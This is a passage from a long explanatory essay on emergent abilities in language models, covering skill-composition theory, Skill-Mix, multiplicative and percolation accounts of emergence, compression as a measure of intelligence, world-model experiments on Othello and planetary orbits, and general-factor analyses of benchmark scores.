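Here H(θ) = −θ log θ − (1 − θ) log(1 − θ) measures how many ways there are to choose the misunderstood texts. KL(x, α) = x log(x/α) + (1 − x) log((1 − x)/(1 − α)) measures how unlikely it is for a share x of random links to lead to a group containing only a share α of the skills. When the left side is larger, a bad concentration of errors is so unlikely for any one choice of texts that almost certainly no choice produces one.

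Suppose each text needs eight skills and the model misunderstands 10 per cent of the texts. The formula then guarantees that at least 80 per cent of the skills fail on no more than about 31 per cent of their texts. If the model misunderstands only 5 per cent of the texts, the limit falls to about 16 per cent.

To extend the result to pairs of skills, Arora and Goyal halve the excess loss, which halves the error rate, and join the texts two by two. A joined text counts as misunderstood if either half is, so the error rate returns to about θ. Each joined text uses 2m random skills, which they treat as m random pairs. Pairs of skills therefore get the same guarantee as single skills did. In general, cutting the excess loss by a factor of k gives the same guarantee for sets of k skills.

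The scaling law for Chinchilla gives a rate for this growth. With N parameters and D training tokens, it is

L = 1.61 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

The last two terms are the excess loss, and increasing the parameters and data tenfold roughly halves it. A model that is reasonably good at single skills should become as good at pairs of skills after one tenfold increase, at sets of four after two increases, and at sets of eight after three. The theory therefore predicts steady growth rather than a jump. Arora and Goyal consider "slow emergence" the more accurate term.

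In this proof, two skills can count as combined even if they come from separate, unrelated halves of a joined text. This is a weak sense of combining, because getting both skills right is easier than using them together in one argument. The theory also concerns understanding text, whereas Skill-Mix tests writing. The Llama 2 scores do not test the predicted rate, because the models differ in parameters but share the same training data. On Skill-Mix, GPT-4 handles larger sets of skills than weaker models do, which is consistent with the theory, but many other theories would predict that too.

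### Whether a model has seen the combinations

If a model is competent at most sets of k skills, it can hardly have learned each set from examples, because there are too many sets. With 100 skills, there are 4,950 pairs and 75,287,520 sets of five. Combining each set with one of 100 topics gives 495,000 possible prompts for k = 2 and about 7.5 billion for k = 5.

These numbers alone don't prove that a model has met something new, since Yu and colleagues estimate that a training corpus contains up to 50 billion sentences. The argument also needs the skills and topics to be rare. After removing 17 common skills, they estimate that the average skill appears in at most 1.44 per cent of sentences and the average topic in at most 0.22 per cent. If all of these occur independently, the expected number of examples of a given set of k skills on a given topic is at most

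0.0144^k × 0.0022 × (5 × 10¹⁰).

This comes to about 23,000 for k = 2 and 0.07 for k = 5. A model's training data could have contained every pair of skills many times, but at most about 7 per cent of the sets of five on their topics.

A harder version of the test used only uncommon skills and gave no credit for a skill that the text mentioned by name. GPT-4 got full marks for 12 per cent of the combinations at k = 5. Even if it succeeded on every combination in its training data, more than a third of its successes would be on combinations that were not in the data. At k = 6 it got full marks for 8 per cent, though the training data should contain only about 0.1 per cent of the combinations. Yu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 is more than a "stochastic parrot", a critical term for a model that only stitches together language from its training data.

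The reasoning is sound, but the sample is very small. In a typical draw, only about 39 of 100 sets of five would consist entirely of uncommon skills, so a score of 12 per cent means about five successes. At k = 6 it would mean two or three. The frequencies also come from RedPajama, an open corpus, because OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's training data. If that corpus were ten times as large, the expected number of examples at k = 5 would rise to 0.7 and the argument would no longer hold, though it would still hold at k = 6. Yu and colleagues checked independence only for pairs. Skills that tend to occur together, such as several rhetorical devices in one speech, would appear together more often than the formula predicts.

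### The premises of the theory

Random links also matter to Arora and Goyal's proof. Suppose that 5 per cent of all texts are legal documents, and that a quarter of all skills occur only in them. A model that misunderstood every legal document would lack a quarter of the skills. If each text instead drew eight skills at random, the theorem would guarantee that a model misunderstanding 5 per cent of texts had at least 80 per cent of skills failing on no more than 16 per cent of their texts. Arora and Goyal allow for separate clusters of text, such as news and mathematics, with random links within each. But they cannot say how fast the loss falls in each cluster, so they cannot say when its skills will appear.

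Some sets of skills may also be harder to combine than others of the same size. *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024) suggests that combining two rhetorical or two logical skills might be easier than combining one of each. A theory that counts only the number of skills does not account for such differences.

When a model misunderstands a text, the theory cautiously counts the error against all m skills, even if only one was at fault. This can only make the model look worse than it is. More optimistically, the theory assumes that excess loss tracks misunderstanding. But a model can also lower its loss by learning to spell rare names, which doesn't help it work out what "they" refers to. Arora and Goyal prove that there is always some question whose error rate the excess loss limits, but the question in their proof, which of two lists contains the next word, is artificial.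 The two versions of Llama 2 that predicted Basque equally well but got different exam scores are evidence against a close link between loss and understanding.

The theory doesn't need to name the skills, but it assumes that the same list applies to every model. This is doubtful, because Minniti and colleagues found that the same puzzles can break down into different skills depending on the training data. Skill-Mix avoids the problem by using a hand-picked list, but the choice of skills biases its scores. Yu and colleagues left out skills, such as situational irony, that combine badly with others, so the scores measure performance on skills chosen partly because they can be combined.

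### Success as a product

Combining skills can also make an ability appear suddenly. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, studied this in diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. Each image showed a circle or triangle that was red or blue and large or small. They trained a model on four of the eight combinations and asked it to generate the other four.

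The model learned to draw combinations that differed from a training example in one property before it could draw the small blue triangle, which differed in two. By the fourth pass through the data it had roughly learned shape and size, but it still favoured red. It mastered blue for the small triangle only at around the 40th pass, and its score for the whole combination then rose suddenly. Okawa and colleagues calculated this score by multiplying the probabilities that the shape, colour and size were right, whereas an average of the three would have risen smoothly.

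They describe the general case with a simple formula. If each of n component abilities has a probability p of being learned at every step, and the model never forgets one, the probability that it has all of them after t steps is

P = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n.

With p = 1 per cent, a model has a 63 per cent chance of having a given ability after 100 steps, but only a 3 per cent chance of having all the abilities in a set of eight. After 300 steps, the chances are 95 and 67 per cent. Once n is large, each doubling of n adds a roughly constant number of steps, about 69 here, to the time P takes to reach one half. Many combinations of abilities therefore become available within a short time of one another.

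The formula mainly delays a compound ability. P takes about 219 steps to go from 10 to 90 per cent for one ability, and about 293 for eight. The rise for eight looks sudden because it follows a much longer flat stretch, 138 steps instead of 10. Its curve is also steeper on a logarithmic time axis, the usual choice in such plots.

This closely resembles exact-match scoring, where the chance of a fully correct answer is the product of the chances for its tokens. A sum with four of its five digits right is wrong, but a different metric could give it partial credit. In image generation, the ability is producing the whole combination, because someone who asks for a small blue triangle and gets a small red one has received a picture of something else. Okawa and colleagues therefore call the smooth curve of the average deceptive. In both cases, though, the components improve without any separate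 jump in the combination, and anyone who could measure the components could forecast the result.

GPT-4's Skill-Mix results allow a rough check of the product rule. The second column gives the average share of the requested skills that GPT-4's texts showed, and the third raises that share to the power k.

| k | Average share of skills shown | Product rule | Texts that showed all the skills |
|---|---|---|---|
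| 2 | 96% | 92% | 97% |
| 3 | 88% | 68% | 70% |
| 4 | 88% | 60% | 55% |
| 5 | 86% | 47% | 38% |
| 6 | 84% | 35% | 29% |

The rule explains most of the decline. GPT-4 showed nearly as large a share of the skills at k = 6 as at k = 3, but it showed all of them together much less often. From k = 4 onwards it did somewhat worse than the rule predicts, which may mean that the skills interfered with one another. The comparison is only approximate, because each figure counts the best of three attempts. GPT-3.5 did better than the rule predicts, scoring 16 per cent at k = 5 instead of 3 per cent.

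The product rule also doesn't explain the progress of each component. Berti and colleagues list detecting figures of speech among the BIG-Bench tasks with the sharpest jumps. That task is close to a single skill as Skill-Mix defines it, so the jump would have to come from smaller components that nobody has identified, or from something else.

### When the links join up

A neural network can infer that two things go together without having seen them together. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) compares this to percolation, the physics of how scattered connections join into one large cluster.

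Suppose the training text contains "a man walks", "a man is stoic" and "a lawyer walks". Linking each noun to its properties connects "lawyer" to "stoic" through "walks" and "man", so a learner could infer that a lawyer can be stoic. If "telephone" is linked only to "rings", no path connects it to "walks". With few links, most nouns and properties are in small, separate clusters, and little can be inferred. Above a critical density of links, one cluster contains a sizeable share of all the nouns and properties.

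The critical density is easy to estimate. Let there be E nouns and K properties, and let each pair be linked with probability p. A noun then leads to about pK properties, and each of those leads to about pE further nouns. A cluster keeps growing if each noun leads on average to more than one other, which requires p²EK > 1. The critical point is therefore

p = 1/√(EK),

or about √(EK) links in total. With 90 nouns and 1,800 properties, 402 links are enough, although there are 162,000 possible pairs. Just above this point the largest cluster grows steadily from almost nothing. Percolation therefore predicts an abrupt start to an ability, followed by a gradual rise.

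Lubana and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial language with 900 nouns and 18,000 properties, divided equally into ten classes. Its grammar sets word order, and other rules determine which nouns can go with which verbs and adjectives. They trained a small transformer to write sentences, unscramble sentences, and write sentences containing given words. The model saw new sentences at every step, so it could not grok by first memorising a fixed training set.

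The transformer learned in three phases. In the first, it produced grammatical sentences after about 100 steps. In the second, at around 1,000 steps, its accuracy at matching nouns with verbs jumped from almost zero to perfect, and soon afterwards it got much better at the other two tasks. The loss also dropped, so all-or-nothing scoring didn't create these jumps. In the third, after about 10,000 steps, it began to match nouns with the right descriptions. Its score on this rose to between 30 and 35 per cent. Memorised pairs could account for at most 20 per cent, so the transformer must have been inferring pairs it had not seen.

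Lubana and colleagues apply percolation to this last phase. If the start of the phase depends on the number of links, it should come twice as late when there are four times as many properties. The experiments matched this square-root rule. The theory is unusually specific for a theory of emergence because it predicts how a threshold moves when the data changes.

The formula does not predict where the threshold lies. By the time the third phase began, the transformer had probably seen many more links than the required 402 per class. The rule also failed on a practical task. The point at which the transformer could unscramble descriptive sentences grew as the 1.5th power of the number of properties, so quadrupling the properties delayed it eightfold. With twice as many nouns, the exponent rose to nearly 2. Lubana and colleagues have no explanation, but suspect that the transformer also has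 to learn a procedure for unscrambling.

*An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) applies a similar idea to model size. Advanced skills are built from concepts and more basic skills, and a model can combine a set of skills if a path connects each pair. This produces a phase transition, unlike accounts in which emergence is slow, such as Arora and Goyal's.

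### Where composition fails

The product formula assumes that a model can combine abilities as soon as it has them. Okawa and colleagues show that this depends on the training data. In one training set, the code for "small" appeared only with triangles. When asked for small circles, the model drew small triangles, because nothing in its training had separated the size from the shape. Further training on small circles, one of the missing combinations, did not repair this. The model learned to draw them but lost some of what it already knew about colour and shape.

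Rare examples cause a different kind of failure. The model learned to change the colour of a shape after about 10 examples of a large blue circle, but it learned to change the shape only after the number of large triangles passed a higher threshold. It needed more examples of the components to produce combinations missing from the training set than to produce combinations in it. A similar problem may explain why Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, had trouble drawing pandas in unusual colours and changed the background or lighting instead. Okawa and colleagues think its training data probably contained no pandas in different colours.

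These are image models, and most of the evidence comes from three simple properties. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) tests a language model, the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, on two Skill-Mix skills it was bad at, modus ponens and statistical syllogism (arguing from what is mostly true to a particular case). With all three training methods, training on either skill made the model good at that one but not at the other. One of the methods stores each skill in new tokens. When a prompt contained the tokens for both skills, the model usually used both in one text, although it had never been trained on them together.

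For this pair, the model had lacked the separate skills, and it could combine them once it had both. We would expect this from the product rule. By contrast, the image model that could not draw a small circle had failed to learn size as a separate property. The language experiment used only 50 prompts, and both skills are logical, which may make them easier to combine than a syllogism and a metaphor.

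## Compression tests and intelligence as prediction

Skill-Mix and the theory behind it start from a list of skills. An older tradition does without one and identifies intelligence with prediction. Someone who can predict the next line of a proof, the next move in a chess game and the next remark in a quarrel must know something about mathematics, chess and people. On this view, training loss already measures intelligence, at least as far as text reflects the world.

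### Prediction and compression are one task

A good predictor can be used to compress a file. If the sender and the receiver have the same predictor, the sender only needs to send what the predictor fails to predict. A token that the predictor gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to send. Suppose a model processes the four tokens of "The cat sat down".

| Token | Probability, given the tokens before it | Bits |
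|---|---|---|
| The | 1/8 | 3 |
| cat | 1/16 | 4 |
| sat | 1/4 | 2 |
| down | 1/2 | 1 |
| Whole text | 1/1,024 | 10 |

Without a model, picking four tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 would take about 62 bits.

The usual method is arithmetic coding. The sender divides the interval from 0 to 1 among all possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities, and keeps the piece for "The", which is 1/8 wide. The sender then divides that piece among the possible second tokens, and so on. After four tokens the remaining piece is 1/1,024 wide, and about ten binary digits are enough to locate it. The receiver runs the same model, divides the interval in the same way and recovers the tokens. Rounding adds a bit or two to the whole message, however long it is.

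Ten bits for four tokens is 2.5 bits per token, or a loss of 1.73 in the natural logarithms used for training. Lowering the loss is therefore the same as shortening the file. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) explain in *Language Modeling Is Compression* that a compressor can also be used as a predictor. If adding a token makes a compressed file three bits longer, the compressor has in effect given that token a probability of 1/8. They used this to make gzip, an ordinary file compressor, complete half-finished images, though the results were much noisier than a language model's.

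### The ideal predictor

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described a predictor that no computable rival can beat by more than a fixed amount. It combines the forecasts of every predictor that anyone could write as a computer program:

S(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) · q(x), summed over all such predictors q.

Here q(x) is the probability that predictor q gives to the sequence x, and ℓ(q) is the length of its program in bits. Each extra bit halves a predictor's starting weight, so simple explanations count for more. The sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 could continue with 10, if the kth term is 2k, or with 58, if the kth term is 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48. Both rules fit the first four terms, but the second takes a longer program.

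Since each predictor's term is part of the sum, S(x) is at least 2^(−ℓ(q)) · q(x). Taking logarithms gives

−log₂ S(x) ≤ −log₂ q(x) + ℓ(q).

The left side is the number of bits Solomonoff's predictor needs to encode the sequence. If the best possible predictor has a program of 10,000 bits, Solomonoff's needs at most 10,000 more bits than it does. Over a billion tokens, that is at most 0.00001 extra bits per token. But nobody can run Solomonoff's predictor, because it would have to run every program, including those that never finish.

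### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) added actions and goals to prediction, because an agent must act on its predictions to achieve anything. They reviewed dozens of definitions of intelligence and summarized them as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment is anything that receives an agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins the coins if it is right. If the coins are fair, it should always guess one head. If they are biased, a more intelligent agent will notice and change its guess.

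The formal measure is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E.

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence.
- E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

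An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of about one thousandth, and one with a 20-bit description about one millionth. The agent does not know which environment it is in, so to earn rewards in many of them it must work out the rules from experience and use them to predict what will happen. According to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), the highest score belongs to AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which chooses actions using Solomonoff's predictor.

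No program can calculate Υ, because it depends on K(μ). Confirming K(μ) would require ruling out every shorter program, but some would still be running, and no general method can tell whether they will ever stop. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) names this as a major limitation of the definition. Researchers can still put an upper limit on K by finding short programs.

The formula also depends on the choice of reference machine, which is roughly a choice of programming language. Legg and Hutter answer that changing the machine alters K by at most a constant, but a constant of 20 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) adds that environments with a complexity of up to 100 bits almost completely determine the score, although nearly all environments are more complex than that. An agent could therefore score very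 well and still be helpless in most environments.

### Compressing images and sound

Delétang and colleagues tested the theory by using language models to compress a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale image patches and recorded speech. The largest model was Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and which Google DeepMind had trained mainly on text. The table shows each compressed file's size as a percentage of the original, so lower is better.

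| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip (general) | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 |
| LZMA2 (general) | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 |
| PNG (made for images) | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 |
| FLAC (made for sound) | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 |
| Transformer with 3.2 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |
| Chinchilla, counting its own size | 14,008 | 14,048 | 14,021 |

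The paper's abstract gives lower figures for Chinchilla, 43.4 per cent for images and 16.4 per cent for speech. By either set of figures, Chinchilla beat the programs designed for each medium, although it was trained on text. The small transformer more than doubled the size of the images and recordings. Delétang and colleagues attribute Chinchilla's results to in-context learning, since it never saw more than 2,048 bytes at a time and its compression improved as it read further into each piece.

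The table suggests that Chinchilla could compress images without understanding them. FLAC, which is made for sound, compresses images almost as well as PNG does. Neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, as do successive sound samples, and a predictor that picks up such local patterns can compress an image considerably without recognising anything in it.

The last row counts the model as part of the message, since the receiver needs it too. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, so sending it along with one gigabyte of data makes the message about 140 times as long as the original. On text, Chinchilla saves 14.7 percentage points more than LZMA2, so it would need to compress about 950 gigabytes of similar text to make up for its own size. Delétang and colleagues found that every dataset has a best model size, which is larger for larger datasets, and that parameters beyond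 that size add more bytes than they save.

The sender could instead transmit only the short program that trains the model, and both sides could then train identical copies on the data as they go. This would avoid sending the weights, but every poor prediction the model made while learning would lengthen the message. Delétang and colleagues point out that this method gives large networks better compression rates, but it would have taken far too much computation with their models. The choice of what to count matters to the theory because Solomonoff's argument favours a predictor whose program is short as well as accurate, and the ordinary loss measures only accuracy.

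### Compression and benchmark scores

If compression is intelligence, models that compress better should score higher on benchmarks. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, using 31 public models and 12 benchmarks covering general knowledge, coding and mathematics. They measured compression in bits per character, which avoids the distortion that different tokenisers would cause with the loss threshold for MMLU.

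The average score rose almost in a straight line as bits per character fell, with a correlation of −0.93. A typical model was about 3 percentage points off the line. Within each of the three areas, the correlation was around −0.95. The models came from different companies and included two designs that depart from the standard transformer, so the result is broader than the earlier finding that models in one family with equal loss get equal scores. However, the overall correlation is based on at most 19 models, because the other 12 were specialized for coding or mathematics and were tested only in their own area.

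Compression predicts a model's test scores best when the compressed text is similar in subject to the test. Huang and colleagues used recent web pages for knowledge, Python code for coding and mathematical papers for mathematics. The correlation was much weaker when they compared mathematics scores with compression of web pages, or knowledge scores with compression of code. For MMLU scores, the correlation was −0.89 with compression of web pages and −0.93 with compression of textbooks. For mathematics problems that models solved by writing programs, a mixture of code and mathematical papers predicted scores better than either alone. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) questions whether code should be treated as just another kind of text, since it has strict syntax and explicit abstractions such as functions and classes.

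This dependence is a reason to doubt that any single measure of compression equals intelligence. A model compresses different kinds of text at different rates, and researchers have to choose which kind to match with each ability. The dependence also helps explain why Patel and colleagues found that loss on web text poorly predicted scores on difficult benchmarks. They tested reasoning models on specialised problems, while Huang and colleagues tested only base models, which have had no further training to follow instructions. Such training changes what a model predicts, so the model is no longer optimised to compress ordinary text.

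Huang and colleagues also left the three Qwen models out of the fit for mathematics, because those models assigned suspiciously high probabilities to benchmark problems and had probably been trained on them. The exclusion had independent grounds, but it shows that a model's score can rise without the model compressing anything else better. Using average scores to measure intelligence also assumes that skill at tasks is intelligence, which the AI researcher François Chollet denies.

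The most important limitation for emergent abilities is that Huang and colleagues deliberately studied only well-trained models, and they warn that the relation may not hold where an ability has yet to emerge. Their straight line is therefore compatible with the bend that Du and colleagues found on MMLU, because models already past the threshold would lie on the sloped part of the curve. Averaging can also hide jumps, as it did with the parity puzzles. Most individual benchmarks were roughly linear too, so there is little sign of such jumps within the range tested, but each benchmark is itself an average over many questions.

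### Why many abilities appear, and in what order

The theory explains why one training objective produces so many abilities. A model lowers its loss by learning any regularity that makes text easier to predict, whether in spelling, chess or contract law, so developers don't have to specify each ability in advance.

The compression view also suggests that a model should learn common and simple regularities before rare or complicated ones. An ideal compressor should adopt a rule once the rule saves more bits than it takes to write down. For example, if knowing how to add three-digit numbers raises the probability of the right answer from 1 to 90 per cent, it saves about 6.5 bits per sum. If the procedure takes 10,000 bits to describe, the savings exceed that length after about 1,500 sums. A table of all 810,000 answers would take roughly nine million bits, so the compressor should learn to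 add rather than memorise. Michaud and colleagues' quantization hypothesis predicts much the same order of learning, once it allows for differences in difficulty.

But this reasoning wrongly predicts when GPT-3 models would learn three-digit addition. The models with 13 and 175 billion parameters both trained on about 300 billion tokens. If one token in a million were the answer to a three-digit sum, each model would have seen 300,000 of them, enough for the savings in compression to be nearly 200 times the length of the procedure. The smaller model still got only 8 per cent of sums right. These figures are invented apart from the scores and the token count, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of about 200 to change the conclusion. Knowing what is worth learning doesn't tell us what gradient descent will find in a network of a given size, and ordinary training doesn't penalize a network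 for the length of its program. The smooth relation between compression and average scores also doesn't tell us which ability the next improvement in loss will bring.

### Whether prediction requires a model of the world

Many people who accept the theory believe that a good enough predictor must come to represent whatever produced its data. OthelloGPT, a network trained only on lists of Othello moves, was early evidence for this view. In 2023 Li, Hopkins and colleagues reported that they could recover the positions of the pieces from its internal activity using a probe, a small second network trained to read information out of the first.

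A probe can show that information is present in a network, but not that the network relies on it. Its success can also depend on how researchers label the board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg got different results when they labelled the pieces by colour than when they labelled them by whether they belonged to the player about to move. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues therefore tested behaviour, reasoning that a network with a model of the world should draw the right conclusions from a few new facts.

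For Othello, they gave each board position a random label of 0 or 1, trained the network further on 100 labelled games, and tested its predictions on other games. Different orders of moves can lead to the same board, and a network that represents games by their board positions should give those orders the same label. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on 20 million games scored 0.70, no better than one starting from random weights. Yet the trained transformer's top prediction for the next move was legal 99.9 per cent of the time. Predicting legal moves only requires a network to distinguish boards that allow different moves, and this one tended to treat two boards alike if they allowed the same moves, even when the pieces stood differently.

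But the same paper also contains evidence that the transformer learned something useful about the board from predicting moves, though not a complete picture of it. When Vafa and colleagues trained networks to identify which player had more pieces, the transformer already trained on games was right 96 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for one starting from random weights.

### Orbits without Newton

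In their best-known experiment, Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network trained on planetary orbits would learn Isaac Newton's law of gravitation. Johannes Kepler had described orbits as ellipses in the early seventeenth century, which was enough to predict where a planet would be. Newton later derived the ellipses from his law, which also applies to problems unrelated to orbits.

They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, or 20 billion tokens. It predicted planets in new systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error at all. They then trained it further to output the force on each planet. According to Newton,

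F ∝ m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its star, and r is the distance between them. The network's forces were poor. When a program searched for a formula that fitted them, it found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), in which distance plays no part. As a check, they applied the same procedure to a simple predictor that received the true masses, positions and velocities, and it recovered Newton's law all five times.

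The network's task was harder in one respect. The force on a planet depends on its mass, m₁, but a light planet follows almost the same path whatever its mass, so its orbit would not reveal m₁. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by supplying two known forces from every system, which should be enough to determine the effect of the masses. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, but it did no better, and the resulting formula was F ∝ m₁/e^r.

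They also ran a small test on three large language models of 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's positions at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the others. Most results were poor. The models had certainly read Newton's law, but the prompt called the numbers "outcomes" and did not mention force. The test therefore shows that the models failed to recognise when the law applied, which is different from failing to discover it.

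### Kepler and Newton in one network

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made every bin a separate token, so the network started training with no information that neighbouring bins were close together, and it never fully learned this. When Liu and colleagues examined the trained network, points on a circular orbit appeared in its internal map as four fuzzy clouds. A network that represents position this poorly can hardly calculate distances or the forces that depend on them.

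They trained new networks on plain numerical coordinates, adding noise to keep small errors from building up. They then varied how many past positions the networks could see and probed the networks for two kinds of quantity.

| Positions visible | Force (R²) | Shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

With a long history the network behaved like Kepler, fitting an ellipse to the past and continuing the curve. With only two positions it had to work like Newton. For a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

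r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t) · Δt²,

where a(t) is the acceleration due to gravity. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, so the only thing left for the network to learn is the effect of the force.

This shows that an ordinary transformer can represent Newtonian forces, but the evidence is narrower than that from Vafa and colleagues' test. The star had the same mass in every orbit. Liu and colleagues also relied on probes. They speculate that the two-position network would do better on new physics problems, but they did not test this.

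The result is a problem for anyone who equates prediction with understanding, because the networks with longer histories predicted more accurately. Liu and colleagues conclude that prediction is "necessary but not sufficient" for a model of the world. A defender of the compression theory could reply that orbits alone are too narrow a dataset. Ellipses compress orbits very well, but Newton's law also covers tides and falling apples, so an ideal compressor with data on all of these would save bits by using one law for all of them. That is a fair defence of Solomonoff's predictor, but it doesn't show that a transformer trained on varied data would find the shared law. The networks in Vafa and colleagues' experiments often seem to have learned separate shortcuts instead.

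### Language as data, and the use of predictions

Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025), in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, suggest why a network may learn more from text than from orbits. Language already contains abstractions that many generations worked out. Few people could invent number words, but almost everyone can learn them, and people without them struggle to keep track of exact quantities. A network that learns to predict text therefore learns a compressed model of the world as people describe it. Lupyan and colleagues predict that networks trained without language would struggle with analogies and with reasoning about other minds, and they call for a systematic comparison of networks trained with and without language. That comparison has not yet been done, and the orbit experiments fit their view but do not test it. In their account, a network's success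 also depends partly on work that people had already done. Krakauer and colleagues make a similar argument when they call language models "knowledge-in" systems.

In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) defends prediction as the core of a definition that applies to both people and machines. He compares six candidates, including IQ scores, reward, adaptation and learning efficiency, using four criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap: a definition should be close to ordinary usage, exact, fruitful and simple. Prediction does best, but Chen concedes that it can't explain how predictions lead to behaviour and benefits. He therefore defines intelligence as the ability to predict accurately combined with the ability to benefit from those predictions, which he calls gainability.

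The addition fits the orbit network well, which predicted almost perfectly but could not use what it had learned to calculate a force. It also brings Chen's definition closer to Legg and Hutter's, which counts only the rewards an agent obtains. A compression test measures only the first half of Chen's definition, and measuring the second would require deciding what counts as a benefit to a machine.

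## Benchmark batteries and intelligence as a general factor

Psychologists can measure intelligence without first saying what it consists of, by giving many people a wide range of tests and studying how the scores correlate. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one test tended to do well on the others, and he attributed this to a single underlying quantity, "general intelligence". Later studies have confirmed the pattern many times. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) reports an average correlation of 0.45 to 0.50 between tests of mental ability in people. Researchers can look for the same pattern in language models by treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a test.

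### How to extract a factor

Suppose that four models take three tests.

| Model | Reading | Mathematics | Coding | General factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 10% | 20% | −2.3 |
| B | 60% | 30% | 30% | −0.3 |
| C | 70% | 20% | 50% | 0.8 |
| D | 80% | 40% | 40% | 1.8 |

The last column comes from the other three.

1. Put the tests on a common scale by subtracting each test's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Each test then has a variance of 1, which makes 3 in total.
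2. Calculate the correlations. Reading has a correlation of 0.8 with each of the other tests, and mathematics and coding have one of 0.4 with each other.
3. Find the weights, with squares that add up to 1, for which the weighted sum of the three scores varies most between models. Here they are 0.64 for reading and 0.54 for each of the others. This sum is called the first principal component.
4. Compare its variance, 2.35, with the total of 3. The component accounts for 78 per cent of the variation. With uncorrelated tests it would have accounted for only a third.

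A second component, the difference between mathematics and coding, accounts for another 20 per cent. It separates model B, which is relatively good at mathematics, from model C, which is relatively good at coding. Factor analysis proper fits only the variation that the tests share, but it usually gives similar results.

In people, too, scores on some tests still correlate after psychologists remove the general factor. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model arranges these clusters of correlated tests in layers. *M3GIA* (2024), which bases a benchmark on the model, describes general intelligence at the top, 16 broad abilities in the middle and more than 80 narrow ones at the bottom. The broad abilities include fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), visual processing and short-term memory. Induction, or working out a rule from examples, is a narrow ability within fluid reasoning.

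### The factor in language models

Ilić and Gignac took 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. They compared these models on 12 tests, made up mostly of MMLU questions. Every pair of tests was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variation, compared with the usual 40 to 50 per cent in people. Test length explains part of the gap, because models don't get tired and can take longer tests, which give more reliable scores. Among the tests with 52 questions or fewer, the average correlation was 0.63. The tests also used only text, while human test batteries include shapes and patterns.

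Ilić and Gignac chose the tests to represent four of the broad CHC abilities, but their statistical model with those four abilities produced no sensible solution. Beneath the general factor, they found only one group of related tests, which combined reading with specialised knowledge. This was not an entirely fair test of the CHC model, because two of their three measures of fluid reasoning were mathematics problems.

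In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they interpret as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Larger models did better on all three. But models with further training to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at language modelling (−0.50), a difference that a single general factor would hide. The sample was small, and the three factors fitted the data poorly, scoring 0.70 on a measure of fit where the minimum is usually 0.95.

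Three later analyses are *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024), *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026).

| Analysis | Models | Tests | Share of the variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors, 82% together |
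| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | General factor, 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | First component, nearly 80%; first three, about 97% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | First component, 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | One factor, 75% |

An earlier analysis by Ilić alone, which Ruan and colleagues cite, gave 85 per cent for one factor. The percentages differ partly because the researchers chose different models and tests. The one-factor and three-factor results may also be compatible, because Burnell and colleagues' factors correlate with one another and a general factor could sit above them, as it does in the CHC model.

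### How a steady rise produces a jump

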